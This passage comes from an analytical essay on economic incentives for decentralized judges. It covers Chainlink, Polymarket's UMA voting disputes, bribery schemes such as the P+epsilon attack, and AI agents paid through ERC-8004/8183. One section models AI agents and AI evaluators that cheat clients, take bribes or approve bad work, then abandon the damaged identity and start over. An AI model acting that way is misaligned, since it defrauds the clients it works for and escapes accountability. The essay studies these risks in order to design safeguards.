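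On these figures, future fees alone would not be enough to deter a broad attack, and the deposits add no protection against a false price. The Foundation probably provides better protection by selecting established companies with businesses and legal identities to lose. It also has reason to want accurate prices, because the whole network's income depends on them. But users then have to trust the Foundation's choice of operators, and they can't use blockchain data to measure how much protection that choice provides.

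## Polymarket disputes decided by UMA token holders

Chainlink's operators can report the price of ether because exchanges publish it all day, but some questions have no such source. Polymarket is a prediction market where traders bet on questions like whether the president of Ukraine has worn a suit, by buying "Yes" or "No" shares. A share in the right answer pays $1, and a share in the wrong one pays nothing. When traders can't agree on what happened, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA act as the judge by voting on it. Most of them are anonymous, anyone can join by buying tokens, and a voter can bet on a question before helping to decide it.

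### From a proposed answer to a payout

After the event, anyone can propose an answer by putting down a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket, others then have two hours to challenge it with a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and the question goes to a vote only if someone challenges that one too. The two sides argue for a day or two on Discord, a chat service, and the vote takes about 48 hours. Trading continues throughout, so rumours about the vote move share prices.

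Holders must lock up ("stake") their tokens to vote, and each staked token counts as one vote. They submit scrambled votes and reveal them a day later, so nobody can copy another voter. An answer wins if holders of 65% of the staked tokens choose it and at least 5 million tokens are voted. Otherwise, the vote goes to another round. According to UMA's *FAQs*, stakers earn about 17% a year in tokens. A staker who picks the losing answer or misses the vote loses 0.1% of their stake to the winners.

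The program cannot check the winning answer against the facts. It pays voters for agreeing with one another, and UMA expects them to agree on the truth because each voter will expect the others to choose it. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point.

Few markets get as far as a vote. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that nobody disputes 98.6% of requests and takes this as a sign that honesty pays, but it may only show that most questions are easy. Hard questions are also becoming more frequent. Devor's *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026) counted 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. The contracts in dispute that April had attracted over $1 billion in trading, according to Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026).

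### What a false ruling should cost

A voter with $51,000 in tokens loses only $51, or 0.1%, by backing the wrong answer, which won't deter anyone who has bet $10,000 on that answer. UMA concedes that the real deterrent is the price of the token. If voters passed a false ruling, users would leave and the token would lose most of its value before the voters could sell, because unstaking takes a week.

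UMA's token is a stake in future work because it is worth holding only as long as people want rulings. But UMA doesn't dismiss dishonest voters, so they keep their votes and earn the same return as everyone else. Any fall in the token's price caused by their dishonesty hurts honest holders just as much.

UMA's older documentation sets a design rule that corrupting the vote must always cost more than it earns. It takes the cost to be the price of 51% of the voting tokens, and the profit to be the most an attacker could take from all the contracts that rely on the vote combined. The tokens that take part must therefore be worth more than twice that profit. Counting all the contracts together avoids the double counting that Chainlink's users risk. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm, described UMA's plan to keep to the rule by using its fees to buy back tokens whenever corruption would be profitable.

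The white paper of Augur, an older betting platform, contains a similar rule. Augur raises its fees if the market value of its reporting token is too low compared with the money in open bets. If a dispute gets serious enough, the platform splits into rival versions, one for each possible answer, and token holders must choose which version to move their tokens to. Tokens in a version that has recorded a false answer should lose their value as traders abandon that version.

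In May 2026 a UMA token cost about $0.51, down 98% from its 2021 peak, and all the tokens were worth about $46 million. UMA says that an attacker would have to buy 65% of them, which would cost about $30 million even if buying so many did not raise the price. But under UMA's rules, the attacker needs only 65% of the *staked* tokens. Every row of the table except the last is based on the assumption that holders have staked 20 million of the roughly 90 million tokens.

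| Who votes falsely | Tokens needed | Fall in the token's price | Loss to the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer of 65% of all tokens | 58.6 million | 100% | $29.9 million |
| A newcomer who outvotes the existing stakers | 37.1 million | 100% | $18.9 million |
| Existing stakers | 13 million | 100% | $6.6 million |
| Existing stakers | 13 million | 20% | $1.3 million |
| Existing stakers | 13 million | 5% | $330,000 |
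| Existing stakers, if only 5 million tokens are staked | 3.25 million | 20% | $330,000 |

UMA's rule counts the whole purchase price of the tokens as the cost of an attack, but the attackers still own the tokens afterwards and lose only as much as their value drops. There is little public evidence on how far the price falls after a contested ruling. The token's long decline since 2021 doesn't show this, because a token can lose value for many reasons.

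These losses have to be weighed against what voters could win from a false ruling. If the true answer is "Yes" and it is priced at a 96.5% chance, "No" shares cost about 3.5 cents each. A million would cost $35,000, if a buyer could get that many at that price, and would pay $1 million after a false ruling. Suppose voters could take a tenth of the sum reported for a market. From a $12 million market they would take $1.2 million, and the token would have to fall by 18% to cancel the gain. From a $345 million market, the size of one that went into dispute in June 2026, they would take $34.5 million, which is more than any loss in the table. A tenth may be far too high, because reported sums often count all trading, and the same dollar can change hands many times. Still, the deterrent looks weak for the largest markets.

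An answer needs the votes of 65% of all staked tokens, and absent voters count against it, so low turnout among stakers can only delay the result, not make an attack cheaper. The danger is that few people stake in the first place. The 65% threshold also lets anyone with a little over 35% of the stake block every answer.

Borrowing tokens weakens the deterrent further, because a voter who returns the tokens after the vote leaves the lender to bear any fall in price. At 20% annual interest, borrowing the 37.1 million tokens in the second row for two weeks would cost about $145,000. Perhaps nobody would lend that many, which is 41% of all the tokens in existence, but a few million could tip a close vote. Voters who own their tokens can get much the same protection by betting against the token elsewhere, as Chainlink's panel members could with LINK.

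### A bribe that the briber never has to pay

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained a cheaper way to corrupt such a vote in a blog post called *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose that 100 people vote, and each gets $100 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The true answer is "No". A briber promises $101 to everyone who votes "Yes", but only if "No" wins. A voter then faces these payments:

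| | Most others vote "No" | Most others vote "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "No" | $100 | $0 |
| Vote "Yes" | $101 | $100 |

Voting "Yes" pays more whatever the others do, so everyone who cares only about these payments votes "Yes". "Yes" then wins, and the briber owes nothing. (In the title, P is the normal payment and epsilon is the extra dollar.) The briber must convince voters that the money is there, but a deposit of $4,949 in a smart contract is enough, because at most 49 people can vote "Yes" and lose.

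UMA's small penalty makes the briber's promise even cheaper. With 20 million tokens staked, at most 7 million (35%) can be on the losing side when the truth wins. A voter on that side loses at most about 0.15% of their stake, counting both the penalty and the missed share of other voters' penalties. A briber who promised voters 0.16% of their stake would need to set aside less than $6,000. Secret voting wouldn't prevent this, because a contract can read the votes once voters reveal them.

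However, these figures leave out the token's price. A small holder whose vote won't change the result can ignore the price, but a holder with 10% of the votes might decide the outcome and would lose a lot if the price fell, so concentrated ownership gives some defence against this bribe. Voters who trust one another could also defeat the bribe by agreeing that a minority will vote "Yes" and share the money, while "No" still wins. Neither defence helps against large holders who have bet on the false answer themselves.

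### Voters who bet on their own rulings

Journalists can study this conflict of interest because both the votes and the bets are on public blockchains. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The analysis also found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power.

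Devor, writing for *Barron's*, randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA voters had decided over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets, and they voted in line with their bets every time. The gap between 36 in 50 and one in five is too large to be chance, so the two analyses probably covered different periods or linked wallets to people differently. In both, voters often judged questions they had bet on. Polymarket nevertheless calls token holders "an impartial arbiter" on its website.

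That proves a conflict of interest but not false votes. Someone who thinks the answer is "Yes" will probably bet on "Yes" and vote for it too. Better tests would be to compare voters who had bets with voters in the same dispute who had none, or to look for people who changed their vote after buying shares. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket called the penalty for incorrect votes a strong financial disincentive, but it is hard to see how a 0.1% penalty could be one.

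Lambur's reply also leaves out voters' influence on one another and on prices. In one market, traders bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to Chinese president Xi Jinping in March 2026, with about $12 million at stake. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On the evening of March 29, a voter with about 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" vote on Discord, and the odds of "Yes" climbed to 96.5% without any fresh news. Anyone who knew of the announcement beforehand could have bought "Yes" shares and sold them at a profit, whatever the final ruling, though nobody has shown that this voter did so.

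*Strange Judges* reports that a voter known as Scout sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that casts about 8% of votes on behalf of holders who pool their tokens. UMA.rocks dismissed Scout after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to regularly betting on disputes while voting on them, and told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout is partly right, since people who follow a question closely enough to judge it have often bet on it. But sports leagues don't let referees bet, even though referees also follow the game closely.

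DL News found that prominent members of one trading chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost on them. One of these traders, who was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets, denied wrongdoing and said that members often disagreed about outcomes. These traders' record could reflect influence over the vote or skill at reading the rules.

### Broken votes and ambiguous questions

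Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reviews several notorious disputes and counts only one as a real breakdown. In February 2025 Ukraine appeared to have agreed to share mineral revenues with the United States. Token holders ruled that this wasn't a full agreement, and it soon fell apart. In March a group of traders holding "Yes" shares tried again. They waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people would be voting, then flooded the discussion with arguments that the February deal had counted after all. Two minutes before voting closed, too late for voters to switch, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be "No". Polymarket then changed its own view to "Yes" so that the vote wouldn't contradict it, and "Yes" won with 99%.

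If that account is right, 99% of the vote went to an answer that Polymarket had just called wrong. The traders only had to convince voters that "Yes" would win, because the rules reward voters for being on the winning side. They didn't need to buy 65% of the tokens or bribe anyone.

By contrast, an honest panel could have ruled either way on whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. Traders had bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, who dressed in military style during the war, would wear one. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* notes that the BBC and the *New York Post*, among others, described his outfit on June 25, 2025 as a suit. But voters had already ruled that a similar jacket he wore to the Pope's funeral didn't count. This time they changed sides several times before settling on "No". A menswear writer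 told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. Voters with bets may well have pushed for the answer that would make them money.

In June 2026 a dispute arose over a market on whether Strategy, a company with large holdings of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Defiant put the sum in dispute at $85 million. A filing released after the deadline showed that Strategy had sold some before it. On June 1 Polymarket added a note saying that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify", and the token holders ruled "No". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that traders protested under the hashtag "PolyScam". It also quotes a trader who argued that voters had no choice but to follow the platform's rules. One critic, who recommended a rival system, accused large holders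 of using unclear rules to save their own bets. The case against this ruling is stronger than in the suit dispute, because Strategy had plainly sold bitcoin before the deadline. But the complaint is at least as much about Polymarket's late note as about the voters.

The largest of these disputes concerned peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and people disagreed over whether it met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. On June 15, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half the votes, which gave a handful of people the power to settle the dispute.

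Ambiguous questions would trouble any judge. Kalshi, a rival market whose own staff decide outcomes, has also angered traders. After the 2025 Oscars, it paid out based on the first viewing figures that the *New York Times* published, although the newspaper printed higher ones the next day. But an unclear question also helps a dishonest judge, because nobody can prove that the ruling was false. The probability of detection therefore falls to nearly zero, and users have no clear reason to abandon the token.

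Polymarket's notes also make it doubtful that token holders really decide the disputes. The notes aren't supposed to change a question's basic intent, and voters only have to consider them, but voters almost always follow them, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the Trump–Xi market, dozens of voters switched to "No" after Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, and "No" won. For voters who want to be in the majority, Polymarket's statement is the obvious answer to agree on, whether or not it is correct.

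UMA token holders have defied Polymarket at least once. In 2024 they ruled that Barron Trump, the son of Donald Trump, hadn't been involved in launching a certain cryptocurrency. Lambur told DL News that the evidence was ambiguous and the voters had "acted honestly". Polymarket said the ruling was wrong. It refunded traders but kept using UMA.

### A proof that depends on the customer

In *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, Williams and Peterson (2019) tried to fix the main flaw in these votes, which is that they reward the majority even when it lies. Peterson also co-founded Augur. In their design, a customer pays a fee to the holders of a set of tokens to answer a question, and the most common answer wins. Before paying for the next question, customers decide which holders told the truth last time and permanently exclude the other holders' tokens. If the holders of 90% of the tokens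 lied together, all of those tokens would lose their future fees.

The oracle is safe under this condition:

I < ½ (p − p′) T

Here I is everything the token holders could jointly gain from a false answer, including from bets placed elsewhere. T is the number of tokens, p is the price of a token that still earns fees, and p′ is the price of an excluded one. For a false answer to win, the holders of half the tokens have to lie or abstain, and each of those tokens loses p − p′ in value. Williams and Peterson prove that if the condition holds and customers always exclude liars, no holder gains by lying. They extend the result to a long series of questions using the folk theorem and, with some further conditions, to players who can make binding deals, such as bribery contracts.

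The folk theorem contributes less here than it seems to, because honesty is already an equilibrium for a single question, and repeating an equilibrium always gives an equilibrium of the longer game, however impatient the players are. The future affects voters' incentives through p − p′, the difference in price between a token that can earn fees and an excluded one. This difference is positive only if people expect customers to keep paying honest voters and shunning liars. The proof assumes the price difference, although that difference is what has to keep the voters honest.

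Williams and Peterson acknowledge the weakest step in their argument. Customers considering one question at a time gain nothing by excluding liars and would do no worse by excluding the honest, so other equilibria exist, including ones where the oracle lies. They argue that customers who didn't mean to reward honesty would have no reason to use the oracle at all. Polymarket's record suggests that a customer may instead disagree with a ruling, pay some refunds and return with the next question. Like the clients Jurca and Faltings describe, it may see no better alternative. In any case, UMA gives Polymarket no way to exclude only the tokens that voted falsely.

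The proof also covers only facts that are common knowledge, which roughly means that anyone can quickly check them online. For any other question, the correct answer is "Invalid". Whether Zelensky wore a suit would probably be such a question, so the proof gives no guarantee for the kind of dispute that most often needs a judge.

Fees may not be high enough either. Suppose a betting site asks n questions a year, each with I at stake, and charges bettors a share x of their bets. Token holders then earn nxI a year. If investors want a yearly return of Y, the tokens are worth nxI/Y in total. Half of that has to exceed I, so x must be greater than 2Y/n. With one question a month and a 30% return, bettors would have to pay 5%. With one question a week and a 25% return, about 1% is enough.

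That calculation assumes that all markets are the same size. With 1,000 equal markets a year and a 17% return, a fee of 0.034% would be enough. If the largest market is a hundred times the average, the fee has to be 3.4% on every bet, because the tokens must be valuable enough to protect that market. People can also bet on the oracle's answer on other sites without paying the oracle a fee. Williams and Peterson call this the "parasite problem" and suspect that no public oracle can solve it.

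### Changes in 2026

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, has called the dispute process "messy" and said improvements were coming. The company's newer American platform doesn't use UMA votes. On the international platform, Chainlink settles the short-term price bets, which leaves UMA with the questions that need human judgment.

In July 2026 OpenZeppelin (2026) audited new software linking UMA to the second version of Polymarket's contracts. The software lets administrators restrict who proposes answers and set a different bond for each question, so a large market no longer has to rely on a $750 bond. Only an approved operator can finalise an answer. Token holders still vote on disputes, but a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a question that gets stuck. OpenZeppelin treated everyone with special permissions as fully trusted and didn't examine what would happen if they were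 dishonest.

Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit filed around the same time alleges that Polymarket's way of determining the truth can be manipulated. If courts can hold Polymarket responsible for false rulings, it stands to lose more than its future business, but an anonymous token holder is much harder to sue.

The new controls haven't ended the disputes. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that traders had twice challenged a "Yes" answer to whether bitcoin had moved in wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unknown creator. Although bitcoin transfers are recorded on a public ledger, the traders disagreed about whether one of them counted.

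## AI agents that can drop a bad reputation and start again

The $10 judge described earlier refuses bribes of up to $495 because discovery would cost it its future fees. Suppose it can open a new account before the next case, and that clients hire the new account as readily as the old one. Discovery would then cost it nothing, so it would accept any bribe. In the honesty condition, u (what the judge can earn after losing its position) has risen to equal w (what it earned before).

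If clients know an AI agent only by its account on a blockchain, it can easily escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, which costs next to nothing. Moody's could hardly have reopened under another name after the mortgage crisis. A good record still brings such an agent work, but losing that record may not be much of a punishment.

### Evaluators who release the money

Agents that sell services to strangers need a way to show they are reliable. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for this on Ethereum. An agent registers an identity in a public list, and clients can attach public ratings to it. A separate list holds the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

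Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed a standard for paying such agents. The client describes a job, names an evaluator and puts the payment in escrow, held by a smart contract. The provider, the agent doing the work, then submits it. Only the evaluator can release the money to the provider or reject the work and refund the client, and there is no appeal. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can claim a refund. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and they advise using reputation or deposits for valuable jobs.

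The evaluator is therefore a judge, and its record is supposed to keep it honest. On a $5,000 job, a provider that delivered nothing useful could offer the evaluator almost $5,000 to approve the work, and a client that wanted good work for free could offer about as much to reject it. The evaluator may even be the provider under a second identity.

In the sample code for *ERC-8183*, the evaluator earns a percentage of the payment if it approves the work and nothing if it rejects it, which gives it a reason to approve bad work. But the client chooses the evaluator for the next job, so the evaluator also has a reason to reject good work to please the client. These incentives are unlikely to balance. Developers in the standard's forum discussion have tried a fixed fee per evaluation, which would remove the bias towards approval if the evaluator were paid whatever the verdict.

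### When a better reputation is more tempting to spend

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, lose its reputation and start again. The reputation has a level F, which measures how good the ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both lie between 0 and 1. Together they determine v, the value of the business clients entrust to the agent each period. A perfect score based on three ratings attracts less business than the same score based on three thousand.

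An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of v. A cheat takes a larger share, θ, and then pays k to get back into business. The cheat also forfeits its bond, which is a fraction s of v. The bond is a burden on honest agents too, because they could have earned a return of a per period on the same money elsewhere. If we ignore the future and the cost of doing the work well, the gain from cheating is

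(θ − f − s(1 − a))v − k

The cheat takes θv instead of fv, loses the bond sv and the reset cost k, and saves asv because its money is no longer tied up. If no agent ever handles more than v_max, cheating brings no immediate gain at any level of reputation as long as

s ≥ (θ − f − k/v_max)/(1 − a)

Most of the values in this example come from the simulations, scaled so that the most reputable agent handles $10,000 a period. The fee is 6%, a cheat can take 70%, returning costs $500, and tying up money costs 3% a period. The bond then has to be about $6,080, or 61% of the business, because it must deter even an agent that cares nothing about its future.

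To account for future work, Gatta and colleagues look at the limiting case in which reputation changes so slowly that v stays constant. Without a bond, working honestly forever is worth fv/(1 − δ), while cheating yields θv − k plus the value of starting again. If θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), each extra dollar of business adds more to the possible theft than to the value of honest work, so a better reputation makes the agent more tempted to cheat. If θ is smaller, a better reputation makes it more reliable.

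Suppose that an agent starting again attracts $100 of business a period:

| Business per period | Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.90 | $600 | $254 |
| $10,000 | 0.90 | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| $1,000 | 0.95 | $1,200 | $314 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | $12,000 | $6,614 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, each dollar of business is worth 60 cents in lifetime fees to an honest agent and 70 cents to one that steals. The smaller agent stays honest only because the $500 cost of starting again outweighs the difference. The larger agent faces the same cost but has ten times as much to steal, so it cheats. Cheating becomes worthwhile above about $4,460 of business a period. With a discount factor of 0.95, each dollar of business is worth $1.20 in fees, and both agents stay honest. The rating agencies in Mathis and colleagues' model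 also sacrificed good reputations for profit, but there the fee was what rose with trust.

Because future fees already provide most of the incentive to stay honest, a bond of about $790 is enough to keep the larger, impatient agent honest. If every agent posts a bond worth at least one-seventh of its business, a better reputation no longer adds to the temptation to cheat for agents of any size. Gatta and colleagues simulated bonds of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% near the limiting case and likewise found that large enough bonds removed every combination of F and M at which cheating was profitable.

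Bonds work less well when money is expensive to tie up. An honest agent pays a on each dollar of its bond in every period, which comes to a/(1 − δ) over its lifetime. If a is greater than 1 − δ, that total is more than the dollar a cheat forfeits, so a bigger bond can make a busy agent more tempted to cheat. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a is less than f. They leave open what happens when the cost of the bond uses up the fee.

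A larger bond can also make honest agents less careful, because it lowers the profit on extra business and so gives them less reason to earn better ratings. In the model, effort falls as an agent's score rises but increases as its record gets longer.

Outside the limiting case, larger bonds and greater patience still generally reduce the share of reputations at which an agent gains by cheating. The simple formula becomes less accurate as ratings change an agent's reputation faster, and the temptation to cheat may then rise with reputation in one part of the range and fall in another.

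Letting an agent replace its identity can only soften the punishment for cheating, because the agent would drop the old identity only if a new one were worth more. In the model, agents that must start again under a new identity after cheating are generally easier to deter than agents that must keep the old one, because an old identity keeps its long record even when its score drops. That result is not an argument for replaceable identities, since each version of the model imposes one of these outcomes on the cheat, whereas a real agent could choose.

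The model also assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. That is reasonable for an agent that steals a client's money, but an evaluator's corrupt verdict may look like an honest mistake.

### What honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses the underlying problem. In its model, many players meet at random, can change their names for free and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", because a cheat who changes names has to go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

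If the $10 judge can always come back by paying an entry fee, it refuses bribes up to a little under half that fee, because taking a bribe gives it an even chance of having to pay the fee. The fee has to be about $808 to make the judge refuse the shop owner's $400. Every honest newcomer must also pay this fee, and needs 81 cases to earn it back.

Clients could instead make newcomers work without pay. The unpaid period would have to last 165 cases to deter an established judge from taking the $400. It would do little to deter newcomers, because a judge caught taking a bribe in its first unpaid case can start again having lost almost nothing, so clients would have to avoid giving it cases that might attract a bribe. An entry fee works from the first case, but it shuts out honest judges who can't raise the money or don't expect enough work to earn it back. Friedman and Resnick discuss this drawback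 and another option, free identities that nobody can replace. Somebody would then have to make sure that each person gets only one.

### Probation and false accusations

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies probation in networks that pay strangers to run equipment, such as Filecoin for file storage and Helium for wireless coverage. In each period, a provider passes or fails an audit. A provider that fails loses some or all of its bond and drops to the lowest tier of probation, where it earns less. It has to pass n audits in a row to return to good standing, and one failure sends it back to the lowest tier.

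Honest providers sometimes fail too. Let η be the chance that an honest provider fails an audit, η + ε the chance that a cheat does, and Δ the gain from cheating. Providers stay honest if

forfeited bond + δ × (value lost by failing instead of passing) ≥ Δ/ε

This has to hold in every tier, and for whichever way of cheating has the highest Δ/ε. The punishment needed depends on how much more often cheats fail audits than honest providers do. Suppose cheating gains $400 and cheats fail half their audits. If honest providers never fail, the punishment has to be worth $800. If they fail 5% of their audits, it has to be worth $889, and if they fail 30%, $2,000. If honest providers fail as often as cheats, no punishment will deter cheating.

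An evaluator of written work or software may be close to that last situation, because competent evaluators often disagree. Qazi thinks networks that check computing work by sampling the results are the hardest to protect. As low-effort substitutes for honest work become harder to detect, ε shrinks and the necessary bond can become too large for anyone to post. Qazi advises these networks to improve their checking before adjusting the penalties.

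A longer probation can weaken deterrence for providers already in the lowest tier. Suppose that there are ten tiers with the same reduced pay, that δ is 0.95 and that honest providers fail 5% of audits. A provider in the lowest tier then loses only about 40% as much from another failure as it would if one pass restored full pay, because full pay is far off whether or not it fails again. Honest providers would also spend 40% of their time on probation because of false alarms, compared with 5% under a single tier. Qazi finds that a single tier gives the same deterrence at no greater cost, unless the network has some other reason to limit pay during probation.

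Qazi also gives an example in which honest work costs a provider 10 units per period and the provider could earn 2 elsewhere. The punishment has to be worth 20, but no bond can exceed 10. The cheapest solution is to take the maximum bond and pay the provider 13.5 on probation and 24 in good standing. The average payment is then about 23.5, roughly twice what is needed to keep an honest provider in the network. Without the bond, the average would have to be about 32.

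All this fails if a provider that has just been demoted can register again in good standing. Qazi therefore requires re-entry to cost at least as much as the provider gains by escaping probation, which is 10 in the example. Qazi counts the forfeited bond towards this cost, but a provider that stays also has to replace its bond, so the forfeiture doesn't seem to give it a reason to stay rather than start again. An entry fee would have to supply most of the 10, and honest newcomers would pay it too.

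Qazi also assumes that each piece of hardware can have only one identity, which a key built into the device can often ensure. But an AI evaluator is software, so its owner can run it under as many identities as they like.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains by May 13. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number of identities at more than 550,000 by October. But most of the agents in the May count were empty entries. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and listed a service, roughly 12,000 in all. The list for independent checks had not yet launched on any of the three blockchains.

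An agent's owner can't rate it, but any other account can, whether or not it has ever hired the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a job. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probable members of coordinated groups. Shared funding alone doesn't prove fraud, but the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same labels. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

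For a typical rated agent, one more top rating was enough to lift the average above 90. That rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. Gatta and colleagues assume that a cheat needs time and money to rebuild a reputation, but at these prices k is close to zero for any client who trusts the average.

Honest agents can also be harmed, because the rules allow scores far outside the usual range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one extreme score could have reduced that average to zero. A disappointed party could ruin an honest evaluator's record for less than the price of a stamp. Such malicious ratings raise Qazi's η.

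So far, agents have had little money to steal. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in the payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it, and the mean was $16.74. It is also unclear how much work a good rating attracts. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents on Ethereum had better reputations, even after an adjustment to the ratings. This fits Gatta and colleagues' assumption that reputation brings business, but the agents may equally have earned their ratings by doing more business.

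ERC-8183 is newer and was still a draft when companies began using it. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported in April that BNB Chain had released the first live version. Virtuals Protocol, the standard's main promoter, had launched its own system on another blockchain, Arbitrum, on March 24. These launches show that the software runs, but they don't show that evaluators have enough work for the threat of losing it to affect how they behave.

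Some evaluators are already language models. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer described a test in which an evaluator asked Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to judge a piece of work. Two models accepted it and one found the evidence insufficient. The evaluator required more agreement than two out of three, so it rejected the work and signed the verdict with its ERC-8004 identity.

### What the remedies cost honest agents

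The larger agent in the example, with $10,000 of business a period and a discount factor of 0.90, cheats if it has no bond. Three changes would each be just enough to stop it:

| Remedy | Size needed | Cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | $790 | $24 a period in lost returns |
| Extra entry fee | $554 | $554 once, or 92 periods of a newcomer's fees |
| Limit on business | $4,460 a period | $332 a period in lost fees |

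The bond seems to be good value, and it grows with the agent's business, so newcomers need to deposit very little. But somebody has to decide when the agent forfeits it. That decision is easy if the agent has disappeared with the money, but hard if an evaluator has approved a mediocre website. ERC-8183 has no procedure for making it, and an appeal panel would also need a reason to be honest, as Chainlink's did.

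A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8183* described a scheme in which evaluators post a deposit, wait through a warm-up period and then receive jobs at random, with odds proportional to their deposits. Spreading a deposit across a hundred identities brings an evaluator no extra jobs, and a client can't pick a friendly evaluator. But the richest evaluators get most of the jobs, however good they are, and those with little money would find it hard to build a record.

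A panel of evaluators offers no protection if one owner can run most of the evaluators on it. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* gives more weight to auditors with better reputations, and its audits stayed accurate in tests where 20% to 40% of the auditors colluded. But it assumes that honest auditors hold most of the reputation, which would be risky if ratings were as cheap as those on Base.

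Verifying who owns each agent is a more direct approach. If every identity is tied to a known person or company, a bad record can follow the owner to the next identity, and the owner can still be sued after dropping the old one. But honest owners lose their privacy and pay for the check, which burdens someone with one small agent more than a company with thousands. People without acceptable documents can't take part, and everyone has to trust whoever does the checking.

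Verification would also have to cover sales of identities. *ERC-8004*, a later draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals, makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer. An owner who plans to leave the market can then sell an evaluator's good record instead of exploiting it by giving dishonest judgments, and so has a reason to keep the record good to the end. But the highest bidder may be someone who wants to exploit the record in the same way.

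Xiong and colleagues propose a milder version that limits the influence of each owner or source of funds instead of each account. They also want every rating to refer to a real payment or job. That would stop the cheapest fake ratings, although an owner could still pay its own agent and get most of the money back.

Zhang and colleagues limit how much clients can lose. In AgentValve, each agent sets how much money it will risk on each of the others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of agents has enough of this trust to cover it. If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a cheat, honest agents can lose at most $20 through those links, even when the cheat creates thousands of identities that trust one another without limit. A payment ties up the trust behind it until the buyer gives a rating. A good or neutral rating frees the trust for the next payment, and a bad one destroys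 it. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

New providers pay a fee for their first link, which comes from a group of accounts that everyone has to assume are honest. Even an excellent newcomer must then turn down any job larger than the trust it has gathered. Malicious buyers can also use up the trust between honest agents by leaving bad ratings, but the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what those buyers have paid to honest agents.

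AgentValve covers payments to providers, so protecting escrow from a corrupt evaluator would require a similar limit on the total one evaluator can release before clients check its earlier verdicts.

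## Language models as judges of markets and claims

Bonds, entry fees and limits on business give a judge more to lose or less to steal. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, would rather have a judge that nobody can pay. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, he proposes that whoever creates a market should specify in the contract the exact version of the language model that will judge it, the prompt the model will receive and the sources it may consult. Traders can read these terms before they bet, and nobody can change them afterwards. After the event, the model runs, and its answer determines who gets paid.

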